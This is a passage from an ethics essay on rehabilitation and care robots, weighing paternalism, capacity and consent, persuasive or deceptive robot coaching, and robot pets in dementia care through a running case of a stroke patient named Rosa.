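Some ethicists think that rehabilitation justifies more pressure than other medicine, at least at the beginning. Callahan and Haas (1987), in *Ethical and Policy Issues in Rehabilitation Medicine*, a supplement they produced with the philosopher Arthur Caplan, complained that ethicists had neglected the field's "quiet, less obtrusive" problems. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rehabilitation Medicine*, Caplan suggested that if patients need time to come to terms with severe impairment, paternalism may be acceptable "at least for some patients in some settings". The argument has three premises:

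1. People misjudge what life with a new disability will be like.
2. Their judgement changes as they train and gain experience.
3. Waiting for that change costs them recovery that they can't get back later.

If all three are true, staff may press a newly disabled patient to train, or even overrule a refusal, until the patient is in a position to judge.

There is good evidence that people underestimate quality of life with a condition they don't have. *Decision-making strategies* cites studies that used a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while people not on dialysis guessed 0.39. People with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, gave 0.92, while patients without one guessed 0.80. Patients might use the scale differently, but *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that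 this can't be the main explanation. Healthy people concentrate on what a disability would change and underestimate how far they would adapt.

Kirschner (2015), in *Physician Paternalism and Severe Disability*, discusses Joel, a former Navy SEAL with quadriplegia from a gunshot wound. Four months after the injury, his kidneys fail, probably temporarily, and he refuses dialysis because he wants to die. Kirschner, a rehabilitation doctor, thinks he probably has the capacity to refuse. But she wonders whether he knows that he could hire an assistant instead of relying on his family, and whether he has been to a restaurant since the injury or met anyone living with the same condition. She would encourage him to take more time to find out.

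The objection to the first premise is that it supports informing patients better, not overruling them. The gap in the ratings shrank when researchers prompted people to think about how they might adapt. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* also notes that people adapt partly by lowering their expectations, so the later judgement isn't always more accurate. The premise also has little to do with most refusals in a gym. When Rosa says she is too tired for the arm robot, she isn't predicting the rest of her life, and she is the best judge of how tired she is. Assuming she must be wrong because she is disabled would be ableist paternalism.

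*Patients' views on their decision making during inpatient rehabilitation*, an interview study of people with new spinal cord injuries, found that their ability to make decisions was often limited at first and grew during rehabilitation. But a change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement, and people who have gone through months of training have a motive to think it was worthwhile. Patients also learn to make decisions by making them. In *Reclaiming Agency in Care Decisions and Barriers*, a patient with a brain injury said that having a say "makes you feel human", because "everything gets taken away from you" on arrival.

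It is also unclear who decides when temporary paternalism ends. *Rehabilitation Medicine* cites research in which clinicians were inconsistent in labelling patients' cognitive impairments "mild", "moderate" or "severe". Doctors, mental health professionals and lawyers also disagreed about which decisions by people with brain injuries were competent. Without a date or a test for ending it, the paternalism can easily last for the whole stay.

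The third premise makes the matter urgent. The psychiatric nurse Michael LaFerney writes that there is a critical time for rehabilitation after a stroke, and that staff can't wait two weeks for an antidepressant to work. In *Public perspectives on acquired brain injury rehabilitation and components of care*, a citizens' jury instead wanted patients to be able to start when it would benefit them most, since someone who isn't ready now may be ready later. The jurors were members of the public, so their view is about fairness and isn't evidence about how brains recover.

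The harm from a delay depends on the treatment. Rosa's programme has 36 sessions, so if she misses one, she loses less than 3% of it. In the RATULS trial, the whole programme helped perhaps two more people in every 100 than usual care did, which is far too small a benefit to justify overruling her. Waiting is much more dangerous for Joel, who could die without dialysis, but this is also the decision that a person with capacity has the strongest claim to make.

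Defenders of paternalism sometimes point to patients' gratitude. *Should paramedics ever accept patients’ refusal of treatment or further assessment?* suggests asking whether patients will later be glad that staff acted as they did. A nurse in *Nurses’ perceptions of patient involvement in shared decision-making in cardiovascular care* says she sometimes "almost" forces patients out of bed, and that they thank her afterwards. The question is useful, but gratitude is a poor test of whether the pressure was justified, because patients who resented it may just leave and nurses will remember the ones who thanked them.

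The argument therefore gives staff a good reason to explain more, ask again tomorrow and introduce Rosa to someone who has been through it, but not to overrule her while she has capacity. A better way to deal with misjudgement is to propose a trial. Rosa could agree to four sessions, with the right to stop earlier, and then decide whether to continue. This would give her the experience she is said to lack without anyone acting against her wishes.

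### Contracts, education and empowerment

*Rehabilitation Medicine* describes three alternatives to the paternalistic model. In the contractual model, the therapist explains the treatment and the patient agrees to take part. This treats patients as adults, but many never chose rehabilitation. After a sudden stroke, a patient may not begin to understand what has happened until she is on the ward. If she then resists, staff would be wrong to accuse her of breaking an agreement.

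In the educational model, staff teach patients what they need to run their own lives, from washing to housing and legal rights. This directly answers the worry about misjudgement. But information alone doesn't help someone too depressed to use it, so therapists also have to encourage patients to use what they have learned.

Under the empowerment model, patients control their choices even when the therapist disagrees, and they may take reasonable risks and sometimes fail. Staff may keep more authority at first and hand it over as discharge approaches. The goals of treatment are then also the patient's. In *Person‐Centredness and Paternalism*, a professional describes a woman whose hand and foot would never fully recover. She wanted her disability to stay visible so that she wouldn't have to explain herself on public transport. Pressing her to move as normally as possible would have gone against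 her wishes.

On this view, Rosa's "I can't be bothered today" may be a good sign. *Rehabilitation Medicine* warns that staff may label patients "noncompliant" when they are trying to assert themselves, which is what rehabilitation is meant to teach them. The empowerment model seems the best of the four for someone with capacity, as long as therapists still give their honest opinion. If Rosa's therapist thinks she is making a mistake, telling her so once and explaining why is more respectful than saying nothing.

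### How a robot presses without words

A robot can make Rosa work harder without asking her. Many training robots adjust their help after each repetition, using a rule like this:

aₙ₊₁ = f·aₙ + g·eₙ

Here aₙ is the robot's help during repetition n, and eₙ is the size of the patient's error, such as how far her hand missed the target. The engineers choose f and g. If f is 0.9, the robot cuts its help by 10% each time. The value of g determines how much help it adds back after an error. If she makes no errors, the help falls to about half (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48) after seven repetitions.

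The robot reduces its help as Rosa succeeds because people tend to let the machine do the work when the help stays constant, and they practise very little. But the reduction can make the exercise much harder for her. Suppose raising her arm takes 30 newtons, and the robot supplies 20 at first, leaving her 10. After seven successful repetitions the robot supplies 9.6 newtons and she has to supply 20.4, about twice as much as before, although the targets on the screen look the same.

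Errors slow the decline in the robot's help. If f is 0.9, g is 1 newton per centimetre and Rosa misses by 1 cm every time, the help levels off at ge/(1 − f) = 1/0.1 = 10 newtons. To keep more help than that, she would have to miss by more. Under this rule, a patient can keep the robot's help only by continuing to make mistakes, so someone who tries hard never gets a rest.

Reducing the robot's assistance doesn't fit neatly on the scale from reasons to force, because nobody says anything to Rosa. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe a framework by Tromp and colleagues that sorts the influence of objects by how strong it is and by whether users feel it comes from outside. The influence of reduced assistance is strong and easy to miss. Rosa may think she is getting weaker when the robot is helping less.

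The patient may not have agreed to the robot reducing its help. She agreed to a machine that would hold her weak hand and help it reach for targets, and few people would take that to mean that the help would halve in seven repetitions. But she also agreed to training, which normally gets harder. The therapist can settle the question by telling her, "The machine will help you a bit less each time you do well, so it will keep feeling like hard work. You can tell it to stay where it is." This shouldn't spoil the treatment, because her muscles have to do the same work whether or not she knows about the rule.

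The robot should then show its current level of help on the screen and have a "keep it here" control. It could also ask Rosa before reducing its help below a minimum that she and her therapist have agreed on, such as half the starting level. Less help than that might make her shoulder sore, so it is a material change in what she is doing.

Defaults can also put quiet pressure on patients. If the next target appears automatically, the exercise continues unless Rosa acts to stop it. A counter that shows "8 of 10" makes stopping at eight look like failure. Some pressure exists before the session begins. Erden and Rainey (2024), in *An ethical assessment of powered exoskeletons*, warn that as these devices become more available, people may be expected to use them, and that hype gives users unrealistic hopes. A patient whose hospital has just bought an expensive robot may not feel that she can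 decline.

A robot's screen can also be used to deceive a patient. Suppose the program shows Rosa's hand moving 8 cm when it has moved 10. To reach a target that looks 10 cm away, she has to move 12.5 cm. This might get her to exercise more than encouragement would, but she is deciding how much to do from a false reading, and she has consented to a shorter reach than the one she makes. If the distortion is useful, the therapist could tell her in advance that the screen will sometimes understate her movements, and ask if she minds.

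### What experiments on robot coaches have found

Most robot coaches use mild forms of persuasion. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026) reviews 39 studies. In 23 of them the robot gave feedback on the user's performance, in 15 it made suggestions, and in 12 it explained the effects on health. In only two studies did the robot itself provide rewards. Two used negative comments, such as "Can you even make it?" and "That was a bad one".

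In six studies, designers built up the robot's authority, for instance by having it say that physiotherapists had programmed it. If the statement is true, it helps patients decide how far to trust the robot's advice. But it may also discourage a patient from saying that an exercise feels wrong, even though those physiotherapists have never examined her.

A rude robot may motivate people to exercise better than a polite one. Rea, Schneider and Kanda (2021), in *Is this all you can do?*, had 24 people do squats in front of a robot that encouraged them with polite or impolite phrases. Participants exercised harder with the impolite robot and felt competitive towards it. They found the polite one friendly, but sometimes unconvincing and insincere. With so few participants, this is suggestive at best. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024)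 reports that politeness also gave robots no advantage in other studies of tiring or boring tasks, though polite gestures combined with direct speech generally made patients more likely to follow health advice.

Xu, van der Horst and Zhang (2025), in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, ran a larger experiment, with 135 participants. Each person played a game with a robot, which then tried to persuade them to stand up and move about. The robot talked to some people about their health and to others about the consequences for their relationship with it. The second group stayed active for longer.

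This result is awkward for designers because the more effective appeal was also the less honest one. If Rosa's therapist says that she will be disappointed when Rosa stops, she is putting pressure on Rosa, but she may be telling the truth. A robot loses nothing when someone sits down, so its appeal to the relationship puts pressure on people with a false reason. An appeal to health gives people a reason they can check.

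A robot can also motivate people by example. In Schneider and Kummert's *Exercising with a Humanoid Companion is More Effective than Exercising Alone*, 56 people did five exercises that involved holding a position. They kept going longer when a humanoid exercised with them than when it only instructed them or when they exercised alone. This seems the most acceptable of the methods that worked, since the robot needn't criticise anyone or pretend to have feelings. But a robot doesn't get tired as a human training partner does, so people who try to keep up with it may overdo it.

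Longer exercise doesn't show whether people felt free to stop, because people keep going both when they enjoy the challenge and when they have given in to pressure. The clearest evidence on resistance comes from an experiment described by Berzuk and colleagues, which used a dull task instead of exercise. Participants knew they could quit at any time, but whenever they tried, a robot prodded them to continue. Almost half obeyed, often while protesting. Many thought the robot was broken or mistaken, and some said they carried on because they didn't think it could respond to anything unexpected.

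More than half of the participants did resist, but they had more freedom than many patients because they weren't strapped in and didn't depend on the people running the study for their treatment. Patients at home may find it easier to ignore a talking robot. One exercise specialist in *Exercise Specialists Evaluation of Robot-led Physical Therapy for People with Parkinsons Disease* (2025) expected patients to talk to it occasionally and then "put it on the side", which Rosa can't do with a machine that is holding her arm.

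Some people like a tough coach, and that is fine if they have chosen one. Rosa could pick the robot's style before the first session and say how often it may try to change her mind. If she says, "When I want to stop, ask me once more, then leave it", she has agreed to one extra prompt but not a second. She should also be able to change this rule on the spot. The rule should never delay the stop itself, so the robot should lower her arm before it asks.

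### Does it help to know that it is a machine?

Berzuk and colleagues argue that telling people that a robot has no feelings and is trying to influence them may not be enough to protect them. They claim that social robots work by triggering responses that people have to living things. Even infants follow a robot's gaze, and adults attribute emotions to simple shapes moving on a screen. These responses probably have biological roots, and they don't go away when people learn how the robot works, just as viewers get attached to film characters they know are invented.

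If a robot's sad voice moves Rosa regardless of what she knows, telling her about it doesn't give her control over her decision. Berzuk and colleagues add that a robot combines the pull of a companion with the supposed objectivity of a computer, and that it can influence people who can't influence it in return. A therapist who sees that Rosa is close to tears will probably relent, but a robot may play its next line anyway.

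One reply is that a person can be influenced without losing control. A human therapist's smile also works on Rosa's instincts, and nobody thinks this invalidates her consent to physiotherapy. Berzuk and colleagues accept that most influence may be benign, and that some of the field's more sensational experiments are staged to exaggerate effects. The influence may not grow with time. In Xu's experiment, a second session didn't strengthen people's relationship with the robot, although those who felt more attached to it responded more to the health appeals. So the argument seems to show that disclosure can fail, but not that consent is impossible.

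Another reply is that the pretence doesn't matter much. The philosopher John Danaher, whose views Berzuk and colleagues summarise, holds that people should judge robots by their outward behaviour, since nobody can see into another person's mind either. He considers it worse for a robot to hide an ability it has than to suggest one it lacks. A robot would hide an ability if, for example, it turned its painted eyes away while a hidden camera kept filming. Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley similarly point out that people don't require nurses to feel the emotions they show.

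This is convincing for friendliness, but Danaher's ranking is less convincing for a machine that handles people. If the robot says "I can see you're getting tired" without having any way to see it, Rosa may assume that it will notice when her shoulder is in trouble, and push on when she would otherwise have stopped. Robert and Linda Sparrow object to the pretence itself, arguing that it is wrong for older people to feel cared for by something that can't care. Their objection is strongest for people who don't know they are dealing with a robot, as may happen with robot animals in dementia care. Someone with capacity can enjoy a robot's company without being deceived by it, much as she enjoys a novel.

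Berzuk and colleagues recommend that designers match a robot's appearance to its real abilities and avoid interfering with people's decisions about whether to use it. For Rosa, this means the robot shouldn't claim to be sad, proud or worried, and should mention her tiredness only if a sensor has measured it. Her therapist, not the robot, should ask for her consent before she is strapped in. If she tells the robot to stop, it shouldn't plead with her or remind her how close she is to the target.

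## Patients with dementia, delirium or aphasia

A patient with capacity can tell a robot to stop, and that decision is final. Patients with dementia or delirium may be unable to weigh such a decision. Delirium is a sudden confusion that often comes with illness or surgery and may clear within days. Patients with aphasia can often make the decision but have trouble communicating it. Staff who confuse these conditions may ignore a competent refusal or accept a confused "yes" as consent.

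### One decision at one time

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires capacity to be assessed one decision at a time. Its test resembles the American one, but the person must also be able to retain the relevant information, and an inability counts only if it is caused by an impairment of the mind or brain. Everyone is presumed to have capacity. A diagnosis, old age or an unwise choice isn't enough to overturn that presumption, and anyone who doubts a person's capacity must take all practicable steps to help them decide before concluding that they can't. Courts settle doubtful cases on the balance of probabilities, so a therapist who thinks it as likely as not that Rosa can decide should accept her decision.

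The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone who can't manage her savings may still be able to decide who washes her. Rosa may be able to decide whether to use the arm robot this morning but not whether to join a trial of it, because joining requires her to understand that a computer would choose her treatment.

Delirium, like pain or sedatives, can change a patient's capacity within a day. If Rosa gets an infection and is delirious by the afternoon, her "yes" from the morning no longer counts, but staff can still ask her again the next day. Anyone who decides for her under the Act must consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity, and an arm exercise can wait until then.

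Dementia usually gets worse over years, but it also fluctuates. Swedish care workers interviewed by Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues for *Robot Dilemmas* said that residents had good days and bad days, with changes in their short-term memory and ability to communicate. In *Healthcare professionals’ experiences with the SARA robot in long-term care*, staff reported that whether some residents accepted the robot depended on the moment or the day.

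Unlike dementia and delirium, aphasia does not in itself take away a patient's capacity to decide. Under the Act, a person can communicate a decision by any means, and blinking for yes or no is enough. If a patient struggles to understand speech, the therapist has to try an explanation that suits him, with pictures or simple words. For an arm robot, the best explanation may be for the therapist to put her own hand in the machine while the patient watches.

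Some people with aphasia say "yes" when they mean "no", so the therapist should check how reliable a patient's answers are. She can ask him four yes-or-no questions whose answers she knows, such as whether he is wearing a hat. Someone answering at random would get all four right an average of once in 16 tries. A patient who gets some wrong when speaking may do better by pointing to a "yes" or "no" card.

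Staff can also mistake a language barrier for a cognitive one. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian care home where staff invited only English speakers to sessions with Paro, a robot seal. Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old Mandarin speaker, used to sit by herself and watch. When a researcher invited her to stroke the robot, she hugged it and told it about her white cat. People with aphasia can easily be left out in the same way.

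### Assessing Rosa before one session

Rosa is deciding whether to let the arm robot guide her hand for 45 minutes. The therapist turns off the television, gives her a shorter version of the explanation suggested earlier, including that her shoulder may ache, and asks her questions about it. Her answers below are invented.

| Ability | Question | Rosa at 10:00 | Rosa at 16:00, delirious |
|---|---|---|---|
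| Understand | "What will this machine do?" | "Hold my bad hand and make it reach." | "Hold my bad hand and make it reach." |
| Retain | "What did I say about your shoulder?" | "It might ache." | "It might ache." |
| Use or weigh | "Why do you want to do it?" | "I was sore on Tuesday, but I'd like to knit again." | "If I don't, they'll put my daughter in prison." |
| Communicate | "Shall we go ahead?" | She nods and lays her arm in the cradle. | "Yes." |

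Rosa agrees both times, and her memory is good at four o'clock. But she is basing her decision on a false belief, so she can't weigh the real reasons. The therapist should try to reassure her about her daughter. If she still believes it, she lacks capacity for this decision at the moment. If she had said at ten o'clock that she couldn't be bothered, she would have had capacity, because people may turn down exercise for poor reasons.

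The therapist should ask these questions just as carefully when Rosa agrees. If staff test capacity only after a refusal, most of the patients they judge incapable will be people who disagreed with them.

Suppose Rosa has forgotten after 20 minutes why she is strapped to a machine. Her decision still counts, since people who can retain the information for only a short time can have capacity under the Act. But she may no longer know that she can stop, so the therapist should remind her of this at each break in the exercise and ask if she is happy to go on. If she says "What is this? Take it off", the therapist should remove the machine.

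### Three ways to decide for someone who can't

Suppose a second stroke leaves Rosa unable to weigh such decisions even on good mornings, and her care home has a robot that washes residents. Legal systems differ on what the staff should do.

Under English law, the decision must be made in Rosa's best interests, which cover much more than her health. Whoever decides must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote down while she had capacity, and her beliefs and values. They must also involve her as far as possible, consult the people who care for her, and consider whether something less restrictive would work as well. If her daughter could wash her with a flannel and Rosa prefers that, the robot is hard to justify.

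The Act also limits restraint, which means using force to do something Rosa resists, or restricting her movement whether or not she resists. A therapist who lets an arm robot keep pulling while Rosa resists is using force, and strapping her hand to the handle may restrict her movement even if she sits quietly. The law protects carers who restrain her only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and only if the restraint is in proportion to that harm. Missing an arm session does Rosa very little harm, so a therapist could hardly justify forcing her through one.

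Most American states instead tell a relative, or someone the patient named, to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. This respects Rosa's own values, but relatives often guess wrong. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of studies of end-of-life choices, found that surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly about 68% of the time. If 75% of people prefer one option, someone who knows nothing about the patient and always guesses that option will be right more often. Rosa's daughter probably knows more about her mother's washing habits than about her views on resuscitation. But a robot is new to both of them, and Rosa's washing habits don't show whether she would have minded being bathed by one.

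Patients can reduce the guesswork by stating their wishes in advance. *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 20 dementia researchers and clinicians in Switzerland, Germany and Italy, most of whom favoured asking people early on which devices they would accept. Rosa could write that she would accept a robot washing her arms and back, but nothing more. Some interviewees added that patients should be able to revoke such an agreement later by showing signs of distress. That seems right, because Rosa would have written hers before she knew what the robot felt like.

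In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes a more radical approach, based on Article 12 of the UN disability convention. The committee, which monitors the convention, rejects both best interests and the use of capacity tests to take away a person's right to decide. It argues that people apply these tests in a discriminatory way, and that the tests presume people can assess the inner workings of another person's mind. The committee says states should instead provide supported decision-making, in which people the patient trusts help her reach and express her own decision. If nobody can find out what she wants after significant efforts, her supporters should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

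Governments have responded in very different ways, and the committee has not softened its position. According to International Disability Alliance (2025), it told North Korea in 2025 to abolish guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making. But Skowron, a legal scholar at York, points out that the committee has given little guidance on how to find the best interpretation of a person's will and preferences, and he warns against confusing the "best" interpretation with the "true" one. The difference matters in a case like Rosa's. She has always insisted on being clean but now screams when anyone washes her, so her will and her preference conflict, and any interpretation has to favour one.

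| | Best interests | Substituted judgment | Supported decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is best for Rosa, all things considered? | What would Rosa have chosen? | What does Rosa want? |
| Who answers | The person giving the care, unless Rosa or a court has appointed someone | A relative or someone Rosa named | Rosa, with help from people she trusts |
| If she pushes the robot away | Her feelings count but may not settle the matter | The push is a clue to what she would have wanted | Staff stop and find out what she does want |

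In most cases all three lead to the same advice, which is to stop the robot and try something else. They differ when nothing else works. The UN approach has the advantage of making staff look for evidence from Rosa herself, for instance by holding out a flannel and the robot's sponge and seeing which she reaches for. But a supporter may decide for her while claiming only to interpret her wishes, which would be harder to challenge than an open decision by a named person. For robots, a good compromise is to use the UN committee's methods to find out what Rosa wants, and to keep a named person responsible for the decision.

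### Should dissent always stop the robot?

A person without capacity can't refuse in the full legal sense, so it isn't obvious that a robot should obey when she pulls away. The case for stopping rests on four claims:

1. People who lack capacity can still find a touch frightening, painful or humiliating.
2. Resistance is evidence that they do.
3. It is wrong to go on touching someone who feels this way, unless this prevents a greater harm that nobody can prevent more gently.
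4. A robot can't judge whether that exception applies.

Someone can be terrified of a hoist without knowing what it is. One of Wangmo's interviewees said that people with dementia can decide only for the present moment, as in "I don't like this robot", and that carers must respect this decision too.

Resistance is a less reliable sign of refusal, because a patient may pull away by reflex or because the water is cold. But a pause does little harm, so the robot should pause in these cases too, except during a lift.

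The third claim applies even to a person who can't understand a wash and so has no considered view for anyone to violate. If Rosa could be given either of two equally thorough washes, one she would accept and one she would fight, and would forget either within the hour, nearly everyone would choose the first for her. Her resistance therefore matters even without a considered view behind it. The exception covers parents who hold a struggling toddler still for a vaccination, because the vaccine prevents a serious harm and there is no gentler way to give it.

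The fourth claim depends partly on technology. An engineer could program a washing robot with a moisture sensor to continue if the patient has been soiled for more than two hours, and a tired nurse might not judge any better. But finding out whether there is a gentler way means trying things, such as warming the flannel, waiting ten minutes or fetching a carer the patient likes, and the robot itself may be what is frightening her. Someone also has to answer for the decision afterwards, and a robot can't. Better sensors would weaken the objection about finding a gentler way, but not the one about accountability.

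Necessary hygiene is the hardest case, because leaving a patient dirty for hours could damage her skin. If Rosa has diarrhoea and kicks out when the robot starts to clean her, the robot should still stop, cover her to keep her warm, and call a nurse at once. Rosa may accept the same wash from a person. If she doesn't, staff may have to clean her despite her resistance, under the law on involuntary care. A person should do this by hand, because a nurse can feel how hard Rosa is struggling, talk to her throughout and stop as soon as the essential part is done.

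Most washing is less urgent, and people's moods change, so the robot can wait for a day when the patient is willing. Suppose Rosa accepts a daily offer of a hair wash half the time, and her mood on one day doesn't affect the next. The chance that she refuses three days running is 0.5³, or one in eight, so she will still have clean hair most weeks. This differs from wearing her down with repeated prompts, because each offer ends when she says no.

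### Can a willing person without capacity consent?

A patient may not be willing even if they don't resist. Care workers told Redmalm and colleagues that dementia often makes people passive, and a passive resident will let a robot do almost anything. Robots that touch people with dementia should therefore wait for assent.

In *Consent to the Use of Companionship Robots by Mentally Disordered Persons*, the philosopher Santoni de Sio considers how much assent can justify. He thinks the debate about robots such as Paro has neglected consent, probably because people assume that patients with dementia can't give it. He challenges this assumption through a comparison with the legal debate on consent to sex. He agrees with John Stanton-Ife that people who aren't fully rational and autonomous may still, under certain conditions, give some valid consent to activities they see as desirable. If this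 holds for sex, which carries serious risks, it should hold all the more for stroking a robot seal.

The argument is convincing for companion robots because the benefit is the activity itself. Someone who enjoys stroking the seal has reason enough to do it, and she can stop when she no longer enjoys it. But with an arm exercise, Rosa would be accepting an ache today for a small chance of better movement in three months, and only someone who can weigh the two can consent to that. A warm foot bath is like stroking the seal, but a bed-to-chair lift probably isn't, because the patient has to understand the risk of a fall. Lifts and exercise should therefore require both the patient's assent and someone's decision that the activity is right for her.

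The argument is weaker when the person is mistaken about the activity. For example, a resident who wants to stroke a live cat hasn't clearly agreed to stroke a robotic one.

British judges have separated consent from capacity in a similar way. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court held, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), that adults who lack the capacity to decide where they live can still give or withhold valid consent to care that may amount to confinement. They must be aware enough to know, and to communicate, whether they are happy with the confinement, and the court said that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. The ruling overturned a 2014 decision that lawyers had understood to equate lack of capacity with lack of consent.

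The judgment concerns the right to liberty and doesn't make a confused "yes" valid consent to treatment. But it is relevant to robots that keep residents from wandering off. Passages quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) show that it could affect care in private homes as well as institutions. The judges also acknowledged that it is difficult to tell whether some disabled people agree or object.

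Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, objects that the court arguably allowed a breach of one of the oldest constitutional rights, the protection against detention except by law. A person who seems content could lose the safeguards that come with detention, including review by a court. Similarly, nobody may check the arrangements of a resident who smiles at a care robot. A patient's assent should add to the reviews that protect them rather than replace them.

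Hung and colleagues show how staff can look for assent, drawing on two studies in Canadian care homes. One involved ten people with dementia and the robotic seal Paro. The other involved 36 residents, aged 87 on average, and Lovot, a wheeled robot that seeks out people and responds to hugs. Research rules usually require a signature from the participant or a proxy, which excludes residents like Mr Lee, who had advanced dementia and no family or close friends to sign for him.

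Hung and colleagues recommend "process consent", in which researchers keep checking throughout the study whether the person is still willing. They describe a care aide who argued for including a resident because he smiled and leaned forward whenever others were with the robot, and because he enjoyed touching things. During the sessions, the researcher and staff took laughing or reaching out as willingness, and withdrawing or turning away as dissent.

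This seems much fairer to Mr Lee than leaving him out, but it relies on the aide's judgment. An aide who hopes the robot will cheer someone up may mistake an ambiguous smile for interest. Staff could guard against this by writing down in advance how the person usually shows dislike, and by offering the robot alongside something else they enjoy. Staff also need to take extra care with Lovot because it approaches people by itself. Of the residents in that study, 61% used a wheelchair and 3% were bedridden, so some could turn away from the robot but not leave it.

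### Telling the truth about robot animals

A patient's assent to a robot means less if staff lied to get it. Redmalm and colleagues carried out 93 interviews at 13 Swedish nursing homes between 2022 and 2024 and observed daily care at eight homes. About two-thirds of the interviews touched on robots. Residents often took robot cats and dogs for real animals. When they did, staff told the truth, stayed vague or lied, and rarely kept to one approach.

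Swedish guidelines are strict about honesty, and a few care workers always explained that the animal was a robot. But residents with poor short-term memory forgot, so staff might have to explain it several times a day. One assistant nurse thought it "cruel" to keep showing a resident the battery slot, and compared it to explaining the special effects to someone in a cinema. One woman whose robot cat had been permanently switched off by staff still praised it for being so calm and kept a bowl of food for it.

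Most care workers preferred to play along when residents treated robot pets as real. In one case, staff secretly replaced a resident's broken robot dog with an identical one. In one home, they gently tossed robot cats into residents' laps to make the cats seem alive. The risk was that residents would discover the deception. One resident, who had received a robot cat as if it were real, noticed its plastic ears and suggested a visit to the vet, then realised what it was and asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?"

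Wangmo's interviewees disagreed about this too. One doctor felt that using such robots meant deceiving patients and linked the issue to dignity, while another participant thought only the person's comfort mattered. Redmalm and colleagues cite Jongsma and Schweda's argument that whether to lie to someone with advanced dementia should depend on what the person would have chosen earlier, because the disease won't reverse. Rosa could settle this for herself by saying now whether she would want people to correct her.

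A reasonable rule is to tell the truth when introducing the robot and whenever the person sincerely asks, but not to interrupt her enjoyment with corrections. Playing along when a resident talks about feeding her dog does her little harm.

Lying to get someone to accept physical care is much worse. Staff told the Swedish researchers about colleagues who tried to get a resident to shower by saying that visitors were coming. A resident who believes this agrees to be undressed and washed for a false reason. Humanoid robots could create the same problem without anyone lying, if a resident accepts a wash because she thinks the machine is a nurse. Someone should tell her once, in simple words, that it is a machine, and see if she is still willing.

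Designers can make such mistakes less likely. Wasic, Erzgräber and colleagues (2024), in *What helps, what hinders?*, ran four focus groups in a German care home between 2017 and 2019 to plan a robot for group therapy with people with dementia. The participants wanted everyone to be able to see that the robot wasn't human. They found it deceptive for engineers to control the robot from outside the room, so in later sessions therapists controlled it in view of the residents. They also stopped the robot from commenting on the news with lines such as "That sounds sad", and had it ask residents what they thought instead.

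The groups insisted that taking part must always be voluntary and that staff should respect scepticism and refusals. Only one of the ten to twelve participants in each meeting was a resident, but that resident's opinion made a difference. When someone worried that horoscopes were unsuitable for people with dementia because horoscopes are about the future, the resident and a therapist explained that the group read them for fun.

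### Missing from the trials

The German groups also considered having the robot help people eat, but they had ethical concerns and the team didn't build it. That caution was perhaps right for that robot. Researchers testing physical care robots are often cautious in the same way and exclude confused patients altogether. The Nyam feeding trial in Barcelona, for example, excluded people with dementia or delirium.

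*Safety and efficacy of add-on robotic therapy for early mobilization* (Joerger, Peper and colleagues, 2025) reports a German pilot trial of VEMOTION, a robot that tilts a hospital bed towards upright and moves the patient's legs while straps hold the chest and hips. The patients had severe neurosurgical conditions, and had to be alert and able to follow commands at least partially. The researchers screened 30 people and dropped six early, including one who became delirious shortly after joining and could no longer cooperate. They analysed 18, leaving out six more who had fewer than eleven days of treatment.

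The 11 patients in the robot group improved by a median of 15 points on a scale of physical and respiratory function, compared with 4 points in the control group, and neither group had an adverse event related to the therapy. But the true rate of such events could still be as high as 24%, because at that rate a group of 11 would have none about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The result also gives almost no evidence about delirious patients, who may try to climb out of the straps. Such research is important for them, because some studies have found that getting critically ill patients moving early shortens delirium. The trial's rule of stopping a session if the patient became agitated would suit them.

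Other studies use a general test score to decide who may take part. *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots*, a pilot at a Danish rehabilitation centre, excluded anyone who scored 23 or less out of 30 on a common test of memory and thinking, as well as anyone with a neurological disease. Studies outside robotics do this too. *The Retornus-2 study*, a Barcelona trial of breathing exercises after stroke, requires a score above 24 and excludes people whose aphasia might prevent full understanding. A cut-off like this is quick and consistent, but the test doesn't measure capacity to decide about the study. It also puts people with aphasia at a disadvantage, because most of the questions need a spoken or written answer.

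Researchers have good reasons to be careful about enrolling these patients in trials, since people who can't consent are easy to exploit and people who can't describe pain are at greater risk from a machine. But if every trial leaves them out, care homes will use the robots on them anyway, without knowing how often the machines hurt or frighten them. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, notes that nobody has followed up the ethical consequences of social robot projects after they end. In *Designing user centered policy for social robotics* (2026), people with experience of dementia and professional experts criticised current policies for lacking provisions specific to dementia.

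English law allows research with people who lack capacity under strict conditions, including advice from someone who knows them. Researchers may not do anything to which the person appears to object, unless it protects the person from harm or relieves pain or discomfort. A trial of a washing robot could follow these rules by assessing capacity before each wash, agreeing each participant's signs of dissent with their carers, and stopping when any of these appear. Alongside the usual results, it should report how often participants objected and how often they accepted the same wash from a person.

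## When a caregiver wants to overrule the patient

Rosa is doing arm exercises with a robot at home when she says "enough". She has the capacity to decide this, but her daughter has seen her give up too early before and tells the robot to carry on. That instruction is an override. A caregiver can also override a patient by starting the robot without her agreement or stopping it when she wants to continue.

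A simple rule would let anyone stop the robot, but let only the patient, or someone with the legal power to decide for her, start it or keep it going. Wrongly starting the robot is worse than wrongly stopping it. If a visitor wrongly stops the arm robot, Rosa loses a minute and tells it to resume, but if the visitor wrongly starts it, the robot pulls her arm without her permission.

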